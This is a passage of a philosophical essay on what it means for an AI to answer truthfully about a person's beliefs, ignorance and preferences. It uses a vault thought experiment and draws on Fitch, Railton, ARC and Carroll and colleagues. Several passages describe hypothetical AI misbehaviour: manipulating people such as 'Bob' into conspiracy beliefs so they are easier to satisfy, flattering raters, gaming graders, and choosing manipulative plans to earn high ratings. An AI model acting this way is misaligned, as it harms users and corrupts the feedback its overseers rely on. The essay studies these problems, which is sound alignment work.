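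"Introspective" here means that the person knows what she knows, and that whenever she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't. Someone who is missing something without realizing it fails the second condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the owner in the case that matters most. Suppose that if the camera works, the owner knows the diamond is safe, and that if it doesn't, she doesn't know but can't tell that she doesn't. In Safe she considers only Safe possible, while in Gone she considers both possible. The AI says, "You do not know whether the diamond is gone." This is false in Safe, so the announcement rules out Safe. She learns that the diamond is gone from a statement about only her own ignorance. Holliday and Icard give the general form of this case and call it surprising. In the vault, even a bare "Yes, you are missing something" could therefore reveal the theft.

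The theorem also fails for groups, because people can't tell by introspection what others know. In the muddy children puzzle, "None of us knows" became false even though it doesn't state a fact and add that someone doesn't know it.

Holliday and Icard also proved that, for one introspective person, three descriptions pick out the same statements: those that always give the listener new information, those that she cannot know, and those that become false if they are said enough times. Some have to be said more than once. Suppose that the vault also held a ring, and that the diamond and the ring are both gone. The owner knows only that at least one is missing, and the AI says, "Either the diamond is gone and you don't know that, or both are gone and you don't know that the ring is." From this she learns that the diamond is gone. She still doesn't know about the ring, so the statement remains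 true. If the AI repeats it, she can rule out the first half, because she now knows about the diamond, and infer that the ring is gone too. The whole statement is then false.

Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, characterized unknowable statements without mentioning announcements. A statement φ is unknowable exactly when it is equivalent to "φ, and you don't know that φ", which is the Moore sentence built from φ itself. With several people, Yamada found, unknowable statements are still Moorean in character, but they can arise in new ways from what people think about each other. Introspection also matters for belief. A person who doesn't always know what she believes can consistently believe "The diamond is gone and I don't believe it", but only if it is false.

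### Blindspots

The philosopher Roy Sorensen called such statements blindspots. According to the publisher's account of his *Blindspots* (1988), a blindspot is a consistent proposition that certain people cannot rationally accept even though it might be true. The idea came from his dissertation, *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox* (1982), where he used it to establish new kinds of limits on knowledge. Dodd (2017), in *Hope, knowledge, and blindspots*, defines an epistemic blindspot for a person at a given time as a consistent proposition that the person cannot know at that time.

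"The diamond is gone and the owner does not know it" is a blindspot for the owner, but anyone else can know it. The AI can tell the guard, and the statement stays true as long as the guard doesn't tell the owner. This is one reason to have outsiders look for what an organization has missed. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) applies the point to risk management, where "p, and we do not know that p" is a useful audit finding but becomes unstable if the institution itself has to know it.

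Other blindspots affect everybody. No human can know both that the diamond is gone and that no human ever knows it is gone. People can be fairly sure that there are truths nobody will ever know, since nobody will ever count the specks of dust on the vault floor at noon today. But the thesis *Frederic Fitch and epistemic blindspotting* proves that nobody can identify any particular truth as one that nobody knows.

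### Fitch's argument

In 1963, the logician Frederic Fitch published a short argument that uses these universal blindspots against any theory on which truth is what an ideal inquirer could know. A referee had sent him the proof in 1945. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the referee was Alonzo Church, one of the founders of computer science. Let Kp now mean that someone, at some time, knows that p.

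1. Suppose that every truth is knowable: if p is true, then it is possible that Kp.
2. Suppose also that there is some truth nobody ever knows. Call it p. Then p ∧ ¬Kp is true.
3. By step 1, it is possible for someone to know that p ∧ ¬Kp.
4. Anyone who knew this would know both parts. She would know that p, and she would know that nobody ever knows that p.
5. People can only know what is true. So it would be true that nobody ever knows that p, although she does. That is a contradiction, so it is *not* possible for anyone to know that p ∧ ¬Kp.
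6. Steps 3 and 5 conflict, so if every truth is knowable, there are no truths that nobody ever knows. Every truth is one that somebody, at some time, knows.

The conclusion is absurd, as the dust shows. Plantinga's argument in the first section drew a similarly absurd conclusion from what an ideal judge *would* say. Fitch's argument needs only what someone *could* know, so the problem remains even if the standard requires only that the judge's education be possible. If the correct answers are the ones a human could come to know, "Yes" is never the correct answer to "Is the diamond gone without any human ever knowing it?"

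Fitch himself applied the proof when defining what is valuable to a person as what she would desire if she knew some truth or other. An unknowable truth would make everything count as valuable to her, because a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true on the usual reading. So he restricted the definition to truths she could know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this restriction, made fifteen years before Shope's paper, as a precaution against a kind of conditional fallacy.

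Philosophers who think that truth depends on what we could know have tried several replies to this argument. Timothy Williamson pointed out that the last step, from "no truth is unknown" to "every truth is known", cancels a double negative, which intuitionistic logic, a logic that ties truth to proof, doesn't allow. But philosophers who adopt this logic to defend their view still have to accept that if nobody ever knows that p, then p is false. In the dust example, this means that every number anyone could propose is wrong.

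Neil Tennant would apply the principle only to statements that someone could know without contradiction. That blocks step 3, because nobody could consistently know that p ∧ ¬Kp. Critics call the restriction ad hoc, and Brogaard and Salerno showed that it may not be enough if being knowable is also *sufficient* for truth, as a definition of truth requires. Take any truth p that someone could know. If people who know something always know that they know it, then someone could also know that Kp. Since being knowable is sufficient for truth, Kp is true, so somebody knows that p. This argument doesn't use Fitch's conjunction. Even if Tennant can answer it, his restriction is of little use to the vault's owner, because the restricted standard would not cover a question she needs answered, whether the diamond is gone without any human knowing.

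Dorothy Edgington's reply, from 1985, suits an idealized judge better. She distinguished the situation a person is in from the situation that person's knowledge is about. You can know now, with your tooth still in place, that you would be in pain if a dentist pulled it. Similarly, someone in a different situation could know that in *ours* the diamond is gone and nobody knows it. Her knowing this would not change the fact that nobody in our situation does. Williamson objected that it is hard to see how she could be thinking about our situation in particular, because her word "actually" refers to her own situation and nothing in ours has any causal effect on her. Edgington later answered that the knower might share the relevant history with us. An idealized owner would share it, at least up to the point where her imagined education begins.

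On David Chalmers's account, the knower doesn't have to believe the awkward statement. He argues that from a complete enough description of the world, one could work out whether any claim is true. Someone who merely supposed that such a description was true could conclude that *if* the world is like that, the diamond is gone and nobody knows it. She could be right about this without knowing that any diamond is gone.

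According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers still disagree about whether Fitch's proof goes wrong and, if so, where. An AI's designers can leave the theory of truth unsettled, but they need a way for the AI to tell the owner what she has been missing.

### Putting a date on the answer

The simplest remedy is to say what time the claim is about, which also worked for the owner's belief, as in "Until I told you, you did not know that the diamond was gone." To test this in the two-world model, let q be "before this announcement, the owner did not know that p". The AI now announces p ∧ q. In Safe, p is false, so the announcement deletes Safe as before. In Gone, p is still true, and so is q, because what the owner learns now doesn't change what she knew earlier. The whole statement is still true after she hears it, and she knows that it is. Public announcement logic has no past tense,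 so the test treats q as a plain fact, and a true statement built only from plain facts always stays true after it is announced.

Specifying the time the question is about helps the idealized judge here, as it did with beliefs. If the owner asks, "Was I missing something when I asked?", the judge can remember not knowing about the camera and answer yes. She could also say what she should have asked instead.

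The date matters when people train an AI. Suppose graders read each reply and then mark whether it is true. An AI that said "The diamond is gone and you do not know it" might lose marks because the graders do know by the time they finish reading. This could teach the AI to stop telling people what they don't know. The dated version avoids this problem because it is true whenever the graders check it.

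The phrase "until I told you" implies that the owner knew afterwards, which is wrong if she doesn't trust the AI. "Before I answered, you did not know" avoids this problem, but it is false if the guard had already phoned her with the news. If other people will read the message later, a clock time is better than "before I answered", because they may not know when the AI answered.

A claim about someone's future ignorance can defeat itself even if it gives an exact time. If the AI tells the owner at noon, "The diamond is gone and you will not know it by midnight", she makes the claim false by believing it. "The diamond is gone and you will never know it" is worse, because it covers every later time. That claim may be true if the AI doesn't tell her, but it becomes false if the AI tells her and she believes it.

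## What do I want? A question about one's own preferences

The vault's owner is pleased with the video and wants to keep the vault's settings. The AI knows that those settings let the thief in. If she asks, "Do I want to keep these settings?", the true answer is yes. But the idealized judge, answering for herself, says no, because she knows about the thief and would change the settings.

The judge's answer is wrong in the same way as her answer about the owner's belief, but this time it looks like good advice. The owner wants those settings only because she thinks they protect the diamond, and she would presumably thank anyone who corrected her. The judge can therefore seem to know what the owner "really" wants.

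Philosophers have built theories of well-being on this idea, and Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, develops them in steps. On the simplest view, something is good for you if and only if you want it. That can't be right, because you might want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. So perhaps what is good for you is what you would want if you knew all about it and its consequences. But you would also need to know about the alternatives and be able to understand the information. Even that may not be enough to choose between two films, because you may need to know how each would affect you, and only someone who has seen them knows that. On the fullest version, something is good for you if and only if you would want it after getting full information about every life open to you, understanding it, and experiencing all those lives, provided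 you also reason well about how to get what you want.

Philosophers call these views full-information accounts. They are about what is good for a person, not what she wants. The drug user wants the drug, and an AI that denied it would be wrong. A fully informed judge seems better suited to the question "Would it be good for me?", but the judge can be a bad guide to that as well. In those cases, we can't excuse the judge's wrong answers about what people want as good advice.

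### Wanting to know, and wanting not to know

When the owner asks whether the diamond is safe, she wants to find out. The idealized judge already knows, and so no longer wants to find out. If the judge's preferences determined the correct answer to "Do I want to know whether the diamond is safe?", that answer would be no. The judge has also learned everything else worth telling the owner, so an AI that told people only what their idealized judges still wanted to learn would never tell them anything useful.

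This is the conditional fallacy again, because full information satisfies the want and so removes it.

Idealizing the judge fails differently when the preference is for *not* knowing something. Someone halfway through a detective novel asks the AI about a character and adds that she doesn't want to know who the murderer is. Her idealized judge already knows, so the judge can't want to avoid finding out. If the AI asked the judge whether it could mention the murderer, she would have no reason to object, and the AI would then spoil the book for the reader. The judge may well regret knowing the ending, and so be able to warn the reader, but she doesn't share the reader's preference.

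We could avoid telling the judge who the murderer is. That works for the novel, because the reader's wish doesn't depend on who did it. It works less well for someone who has had a medical test and doesn't want the result, because she might feel differently if she knew the test had found something doctors could treat. The judge has to learn the result to find out whether the patient would keep her wish under full information, but after learning it, the judge can no longer have that wish. A judge who doesn't learn the result can share the wish but can't say whether it is wise.

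### The angry squash player

Some preferences depend on a condition that the ideal self lacks. In the best-known example, from Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975), a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Michael Smith, in *Internal Reasons* (1995), used the case to test theories on which your reasons to act depend on what an ideal version of you would want.

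The ideal version of the player is calm and wants to walk across the court and shake his opponent's hand. But the actual player is still furious, and if he gets close enough to shake hands he may lose control and hit his opponent with the racquet, so he should keep away.

Suppose the actual player asks, "Do I want to shake his hand?" and "Should I shake his hand?" The true answer to both is no, but the calm player, going by his own wishes, answers yes to both. So the calm player is wrong about both what the actual player wants and what is good for him. In the case of the vault's settings, the judge was wrong only about what the owner wanted.

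The idealized judge in the vault has only gained knowledge, which need not make anyone calmer. But knowledge and skill can cause the same trouble as calmness. Shemmer describes an ideal self who has tasted many good wines and wants an expensive bottle, which the actual person wouldn't enjoy enough to justify the price. In the vault, a judge who understood all the machinery might want to switch off the automatic controls and work it by hand. The owner doesn't understand the machinery and could lock herself in if she tried this.

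Peter Railton and Smith have the ideal self advise the actual self rather than choose for herself. On that view, the calm player would tell the angry one to go home. But the idealization may still have changed the adviser's own preferences.

### Preferences that learning creates

Shemmer also imagines a fully informed self who has a religious conversion. The information makes converting reasonable but not required. If he had learned the same facts in another order, or from another teacher, he might not have converted. There would then be no single answer to what he would want if he knew everything.

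The order of experiences matters for smaller preferences too. Someone who starts with the finest wine may find every ordinary bottle disappointing, while someone who works up to it may enjoy them all. Both end up having tasted the same wines, but they might give different advice to a friend who has tasted none.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this whole approach to well-being is unworkable. The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs his argument as a series of choices about how the ideal self could learn what different lives are like:

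- She might not live the lives at all. But some experiences may carry information that she can't get in any other way.
- She might live them one after another and remember them all. Then she brings the earlier lives with her into the later ones. Someone who remembers living in Paris and Tokyo can't find out what it is like to spend a whole life in one village and know nothing else.
- She might forget each life before starting the next. Then she can experience each one as it would really be, but she judges the lives from different points of view, and her judgements may conflict.

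In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati makes two related objections, which Norlin (1995) summarized in a review. One is that what is good for you has to connect with what you care about, and you may not care what your ideal self wants. For example, a person who freely points out her friends' faults may have no idea how uncomfortable this makes them. Her ideal self would need empathy to understand it. But if she has no empathy herself, her ideal self's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants her to.

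Rosati also objects that no such advisor could exist. Appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different sort of person from appreciating a life of determined insensitivity, whereas you can compare liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have no settled personality of her own on which to base a preference for either.

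Philosophers have defended full-information accounts in several ways. Norlin thought that Rosati had found problems with the advisor but hadn't proved that such an advisor is impossible. He also pointed out that the objections apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about one's options. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her, so an account that starts from her motives needn't ignore what kind of person she wants to be. Among the other replies Gwern collects, Anton Tupa argues that the advisor could know enough facts about a life to assess it without seeing it from the inside, and Stephen Campbell argues that the advisor could compare lives two at a time and produce a rough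 ranking. Gwern himself replies that Sobel demands an advisor who never makes mistakes, which no moral theory could supply.

I find these replies more helpful for a theory of well-being than for grading an AI's answers. A rough ranking may be enough to choose a career, but a grader who must mark "You would want this" right or wrong needs to know which informed self to consult. Norlin's limit on information would also be a problem in the vault case, where we idealized the owner so that she could learn things, including new concepts, that she can't learn now.

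One reader of Gwern's essay suggested that if some informed versions of you recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. An AI could report this too, by telling its owner, "If you learned everything I know, you might come to want this, depending on how you learned it." The owner could use that answer, even though no single judge would give it.

Another reader quoted the philosopher David Enoch's doubt about why anyone would idealize. We put fresh batteries in a watch because we want it to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to prefer a watch that worked. Enoch was objecting to the view that our wants *make* things good, because if they do, it is unclear why informed wants should do this any better than uninformed ones. But the analogy also fits the question "What do I want?"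 A person's present preference is like the time. We have reason to improve whatever measures it, but giving the person new information may change the preference itself.

### A ten-second advertisement

ARC met this problem when it considered how to use honest answers to give an AI its goals. Christiano and colleagues proposed that the AI find out whom a person would trust to decide things for her, usually herself a day later. That person would choose someone in turn, and so on for a long time. The AI would then do what the last person in the chain liked best. This would let people defer to wiser versions of themselves on questions they don't yet understand, but anything that changed their values along the way would also change what the AI tried to achieve.

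In ARC's example, you watch a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. Five years later, you decide that paperclips are great and devote your time to making them. By your judgment at that point, this is an excellent outcome and the AI should help. You can review your reasoning and find nothing wrong with it, so you have no reason to reward the AI for warning you about the advertisement.

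ARC's narrow questions miss this. If you can't understand why the advertisement works, its effect on you is chance as far as you can tell. So ARC tried a way of discounting such effects without anyone having to detect them. Before you saw the advertisement, you might have seen any of many others instead, and you had no strong preference among them. The AI could predict what you would value after seeing each one. If nearly all of those versions of you think a world full of paperclips would be bad, the one who likes it probably shouldn't be trusted.

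This relies on manipulation being rare, but Christiano and colleagues noticed that good conditions can be rare too. If people would slowly go mad in any atmosphere slightly different from ours, an AI that averaged over all the atmospheres it could give them would conclude that madness was the normal result of careful thought. ARC proposed trusting conditions more if they resemble the ones people are adapted to. That may be enough for air, but it is harder to apply to education. Most of the books you might read this year won't change your values, and if one does, the fact that it is unusual doesn't tell you whether it taught you something or manipulated you.

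ARC called this its best guess and expected it to need much more work. It isn't clear, for instance, that an AI could answer questions about what an adversary might have done but didn't.

The idealized judge faces the same problem, because someone has to decide how she learns what the AI knows. If the AI decides, it can choose the order in which she learns things and the examples that make them vivid. Even if everything it tells her is true, she could end up with preferences that another honest course of teaching wouldn't have given her. An AI rewarded for satisfying the judge would then have a reason to predict a course of teaching that left her easy to satisfy.

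### What asking does to people

The judge's education is imaginary, but asking real people a question may also change them. In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman published experiments on how people are affected by predicting their own behaviour. In the best known, callers asked one group whether they thought they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 48 per cent said they would, and about 31 per cent of the whole group agreed when they were actually asked a few days later. In a second group, who were asked without first making a prediction, about 4 per cent agreed.

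If the second group is a fair guide, the first group's prediction was 44 percentage points too high when they made it. But making it apparently changed what they did, so it ended up only 17 points too high. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". According to *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015), he thought that people who predict an action form a mental script of it, which comes back to them when they get the chance to act.

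Psychologists now call this the question-behaviour effect, and many have tried to use it to do good. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, telephoned students before an election and asked whether they would vote. Again the students overestimated how likely they were to vote, and again making the prediction made them more likely to do it. The sample was small, however, and a later American experiment described in J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States* found no significant effect on turnout.

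Reviews that pool many studies have found smaller effects as the methods became stricter. Researchers measure the effect in standard deviations so they can compare different kinds of behaviour. For something that half of people do anyway, an effect of 0.24 would raise the share to about 60 per cent, and an effect of 0.06 to 52 or 53 per cent.

| Review | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, 2015 | 116 published tests, many kinds of behaviour | 0.24 |
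| The same, corrected for publication bias | | 0.15 |
| An earlier review by Rodrigues and others, 2015 | 33 randomized trials, health behaviour | 0.09 |
| Miles and colleagues, 2020 | 43 randomized trials, health behaviour | 0.06 |
| The same, preregistered trials only | 6 trials, about 59,000 people | −0.02 |

Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title as Wood and colleagues' review, explained why the first two reviews' results differed so much. Wood and colleagues had found an effect of 0.29 for health behaviour alone, but they had included non-randomized studies and hadn't formally assessed each study's risk of bias. Publication bias is also a particular danger here, because researchers often test the effect as a small part of a larger study and don't report it if they find nothing.

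Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, protects against this. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found no sign of the effect in the six preregistered trials, although their results varied a good deal, and an effect of 0.09 in the other 37. Miles and colleagues still concluded that the effect was probably real, because it was 0.07 in the trials with a low risk of bias. Other researchers are more confident. UC Irvine's *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016) reports on an analysis of 104 studies with more than 2 million participants, which concluded that asking people about an action can produce consistent changes in what they do.

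Sherman's jump from 4 to 31 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what one question usually does. A single neutral question from an AI, such as "Do you plan to inspect the vault tonight?", would probably have little effect on the owner. These experiments also measured what people did, which may change even if what they want does not. But an AI that talks to someone every day has many more ways to influence her than a questionnaire does, and its training may have rewarded it for using them.

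### Which preferences should an AI satisfy?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward. In the usual version, one fixed reward function represents what people want. Carroll and colleagues added the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. They called the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It works as follows:

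1. At time t the world is in state s_t, the person is in cognitive state θ_t, and the AI takes an action a_t.
2. The action affects both the world and the person. The model gives the probability of each new pair s_{t+1} and θ_{t+1}.
3. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which scores what has just happened.

The same person can now score the same event differently at different times, so "maximize the reward" doesn't determine what the AI should do until someone specifies which θ to use for scoring.

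In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives seeing them a score of −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives it a score of +100. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, while Bob the believer would want the AI always to show them. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

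Suppose that the AI tries to maximize Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, and that doing nothing scores 0 while he is in his natural state. Over H steps, constant conspiracy theories score −100 once and +100 on each of the remaining steps, for a total of 100(H − 2). With three or more steps, this is better than doing nothing, so the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which makes him easier to satisfy.

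Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI might have instead.

| Objective | What it rewards | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfying each moment's preferences at that moment | Pays the AI to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Whatever the person approves of at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Satisfying the preferences she started with | Can stop her from changing her mind |
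| Natural shifts reward | Satisfying the preferences she would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfying current preferences without altering how they would have developed | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Satisfying her at the next step only | Can still favour quick manipulation |
| Privileged reward | Satisfying one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
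| ParetoUD | Doing at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences she could have | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward is even worse for Bob than real-time reward. Even if the AI has only one step, final reward favors showing him a conspiracy theory, because Bob does the scoring afterwards, when he will be glad he saw it. Initial reward protects him if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist and then recovers, it rewards the AI for converting him back.

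An AI that serves your initial preferences can still have reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their case, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI that maximizes his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he no longer has that ambition and now scores every step of this life at −10.

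These objectives resemble methods that companies already use. Training a recommender system on clicks is close to using real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of its finished answers is closer to using final reward, which the chatbot can earn by flattering people into approving. Training a chatbot over long conversations against a fixed model of someone's preferences is closer to using initial reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a man called Charlie, who at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

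Making the AI plan less far ahead helps only sometimes. A short horizon can leave too little time for influence to increase reward, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues proved a converse for a simple class of cases in which the AI can permanently change a person. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average of real-time reward after the change than without it, then every optimal policy makes the change if the horizon is long enough. But a short horizon can also exclude the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

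An AI that served the idealized judge's preferences would have a privileged reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should do what people would want if, among other things, they knew more. Carroll and colleagues put this proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, in the same category. They see nothing wrong with this objective if someone has picked the right preferences, but picking them is the hard part. Serving the chosen preferences can also lead a person away from them, as it did with Derek. Their analysis also covers only cognitive states that the person could reach, which may leave out the ideal ones.

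The mathematics doesn't determine which preferences are right either. Carroll and colleagues point out that all the numbers in Bob's case also fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. For example, the AI might offer lessons to a boy who hates reading but will love it once he starts. He scores the first lesson at −100 and later ones at +100. Most people would want the AI to teach him, but in the model his case is identical to Bob's.

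ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' proposal, avoids the choice by requiring unanimity. The AI may influence someone only if every version of her that could result would judge the AI's policy at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one for which no other passing policy is better for some versions and worse for none. The unanimity requirement rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out teaching the boy to read, since he objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings the AI would be unable to act, and suggest that this might be a reason to reconsider building it.

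The model also makes it hard to express some of the preferences that matter most here. A reward function scores what happens in the world, not changes in a person's cognitive state. Bob can object directly to conspiracy theories, but he can object to becoming someone who enjoys them only by giving low scores to whatever would change him that way. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score such changes directly, which might help separate influence people accept from influence they don't.

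Later work has moved from preventing influence towards deciding which influence is acceptable. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes current methods for treating either a fixed set of values or a user's current preferences as a static target. It quotes a proposal by Kanwal and Tran, also from 2026, that alignment should be about "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on Carroll and colleagues' model and holds that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. If that is right, an AI's designers have to decide which changes in a person's preferences to accept, because they can't avoid the problem by telling the AI to leave people as they are. The person may also judge a change differently before and after it happens.

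## Separating the judge from the person judged

When the owner asked what she believed, what she was missing and what she wanted, the idealized judge answered truthfully about herself. Learning what the AI knows had changed all three, so her answers didn't describe the owner. But the judge could describe the owner instead, just as a doctor who has seen a scan can say that her patient still thinks he is healthy, even though she no longer thinks so.

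### The split standard

Let w be the actual world, in which the owner has seen only the video and asks her question. Let w* be the world in which she has learned everything relevant that the AI knows, and let J* be the judge she has become there. There are then two ways to use J*:

- On the naive standard, the correct answer is J*'s verdict about w*, the world she lives in.
- On the split standard, the correct answer is J*'s verdict about w, the world in which the owner asked.

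If J* makes no mistakes about either world, the naive standard gives T(w*) and the split standard gives T(w), where T(w) is the true answer to the question in w. The naive standard is therefore wrong exactly when the owner's education would change the answer. Her education wouldn't bring back the diamond, so both standards get the question about the diamond right.

| The owner's question | Naive verdict (about w*) | Split verdict (about w) | True answer |
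|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond safe? | No | No | No |
| Do I believe the diamond is safe? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Am I missing something? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do I want to keep these settings? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do I want to know whether the diamond is safe? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has any human learned the AI's ontology? | Yes | No | No |

The split standard also works for "Has the diamond gone without any human knowing it?", where choosing different ideal conditions for each question failed. J* knows that the diamond has gone, so the answer in w* is no. But she can tell that nobody in w knows it, so her verdict about w is yes.

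Plantinga's proof that some human must already have learned everything relevant fails too. Let Q again be the statement that some human has done so. Under the split definition, p is true in w if and only if, were Q the case, the judge would assert that p is true *in w*. If we substitute Q for p, a judge who exists must still assert, correctly, that Q is true in her own world. But Plantinga's conclusion requires her to assert that Q is true in w, and she will deny this because nobody in w has learned what the AI knows.

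Someone has to reword the owner's question before putting it to J*, because what "I" and "now" refer to depends on who is speaking and when. If J* heard "Do I believe the diamond is safe?", she would naturally answer for herself. A grader could instead ask her, "When the owner asked, having seen only the video, did she believe the diamond was safe?"

This resembles the earlier remedy of dating the question, but it covers more cases. Dating works when the judge can remember the specified time. The owner might ask what she will believe at midnight if nobody tells her anything more. J* can't remember such a midnight, because by then she has already learned about the camera, but she can still work out what would happen in w.

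### Advice and example

Philosophers first separated the judge from the person judged to define what is good for a person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton imagined giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about himself and his circumstances. He called this idealized person A+. Railton then asked what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

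Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, Lonnie's idealized self, knows this. He would want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place, so clear liquids are what is good for Lonnie. But if Lonnie asked an AI "What do I want?", the right answer would be milk, and Lonnie-Plus could also give the AI that answer. Even when the judge is separated from the person judged, whether the judge should report the person's wishes or improve on them depends on the question.

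Railton noted in a footnote that A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, because he knows there is none left to get, but might still want to want more if he were in A's place. Railton also admitted that A+ may be unable to set aside his own desires completely when he thinks about A. He wrote that "interference effects come with the territory", and compared this to how asking people about their preferences tends to affect the preferences they express.

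The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) says Railton designed this account to avoid the fallacy, and raises the question of whether it does. The phrase "were he to find himself" in A's place leaves some room for doubt, because it adds a second imaginary change to the first. If A+ thinks of himself as about to turn into A, he expects to lose nearly everything he knows, and he might dread that loss even though A isn't losing anything.

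Michael Smith's version avoids this by keeping each self in its own circumstances. In the introduction to *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith (2004) restated the contrast he had drawn in *Internal Reasons*. On the example model, you have reason to do what your ideal self wants to do in his ideal circumstances, whereas on the advice model, you have reason to do what he wants *you* to do in your actual circumstances. The calm squash player would shake his opponent's hand, but he would advise his angry self to stay away.

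Other ideals raise the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), John McDowell tied a person's reasons to what she would be motivated to do if she were fully virtuous. Bernard Williams objected that people have some reasons only because they are not fully virtuous. For example, someone who gives in easily to temptation may have a reason to keep no whisky in the house, while a perfectly temperate person would have no such reason. Critics then made the same objection to Williams's own theory, which appealed to what people would want if they deliberated soundly. They argued that some people have reasons that come from deliberating badly.

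The advice model doesn't explain why your ideal self would have any desires about what you do, a puzzle the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Matthew Bedke. A fully informed and rational person might not care about a confused stranger who shares her past. This matters less when the owner asks what she herself believes or wants, because J* can answer without caring about her, just as J* can say where the diamond is without caring about it. But when the owner asks what she *should* do, J* needs some concern for her.

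Such questions also bring back the problem that different courses of teaching could leave the judge with different preferences. Two accurate judges would agree that the owner wants to keep her settings, since that is a fact about her, but they might give her different advice. Smith thought that ideal selves' desires could justify something only if all ideal selves converged on the same desires, because otherwise the desires would be too arbitrary. He accepted that they might not converge, in which case nobody has any reasons of this kind. In a 1996 review of *Internal Reasons*, Lee Overton found no obvious ground for expecting convergence, since a person could revise her desires rationally and still keep some arbitrary ones. The split standard doesn't depend on whether ideal selves would converge, as long as the question is about what the owner in fact wants.

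### ARC's version

ARC had a different reason for separating the judge from the person judged. It wanted to stop an AI from gaining by manipulation. Suppose the AI is choosing between two plans. One earns resources honestly in a competitive economy. The other earns nothing, but manipulates people until they are delighted with the result. If the AI chooses by predicting how the people in each future will rate that future, it will pick the manipulative plan.

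Christiano and colleagues proposed separating "the human we are asking to evaluate a world" from "the humans in that world". One evaluator would compare two futures from outside. Making the people in one future easy to please would not raise its score, because they don't score it. The evaluator wouldn't live in the future she judges, but she could learn about it by asking the AI what it predicts would happen there. People already do this on a smaller scale when they judge the actions proposed for the vault.

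This applies the split standard's division of labour to ratings instead of answers. But J* has absorbed the AI's whole picture of the world, while ARC's evaluator is much more like us and has to rely on the AI's honest answers to questions she already understands.

ARC thought the basic idea could probably work but expected serious complications, especially because the evaluator may have different preferences from everyone in the world she is evaluating. She might mark down a future because its people have taken up a religion or a kind of music that she dislikes. Decoupling protects only against manipulation of the people she judges. If the AI can influence the evaluator, it can raise the scores of any futures it likes, so it still matters how she came to hold her views.

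### The chameleon and the fink

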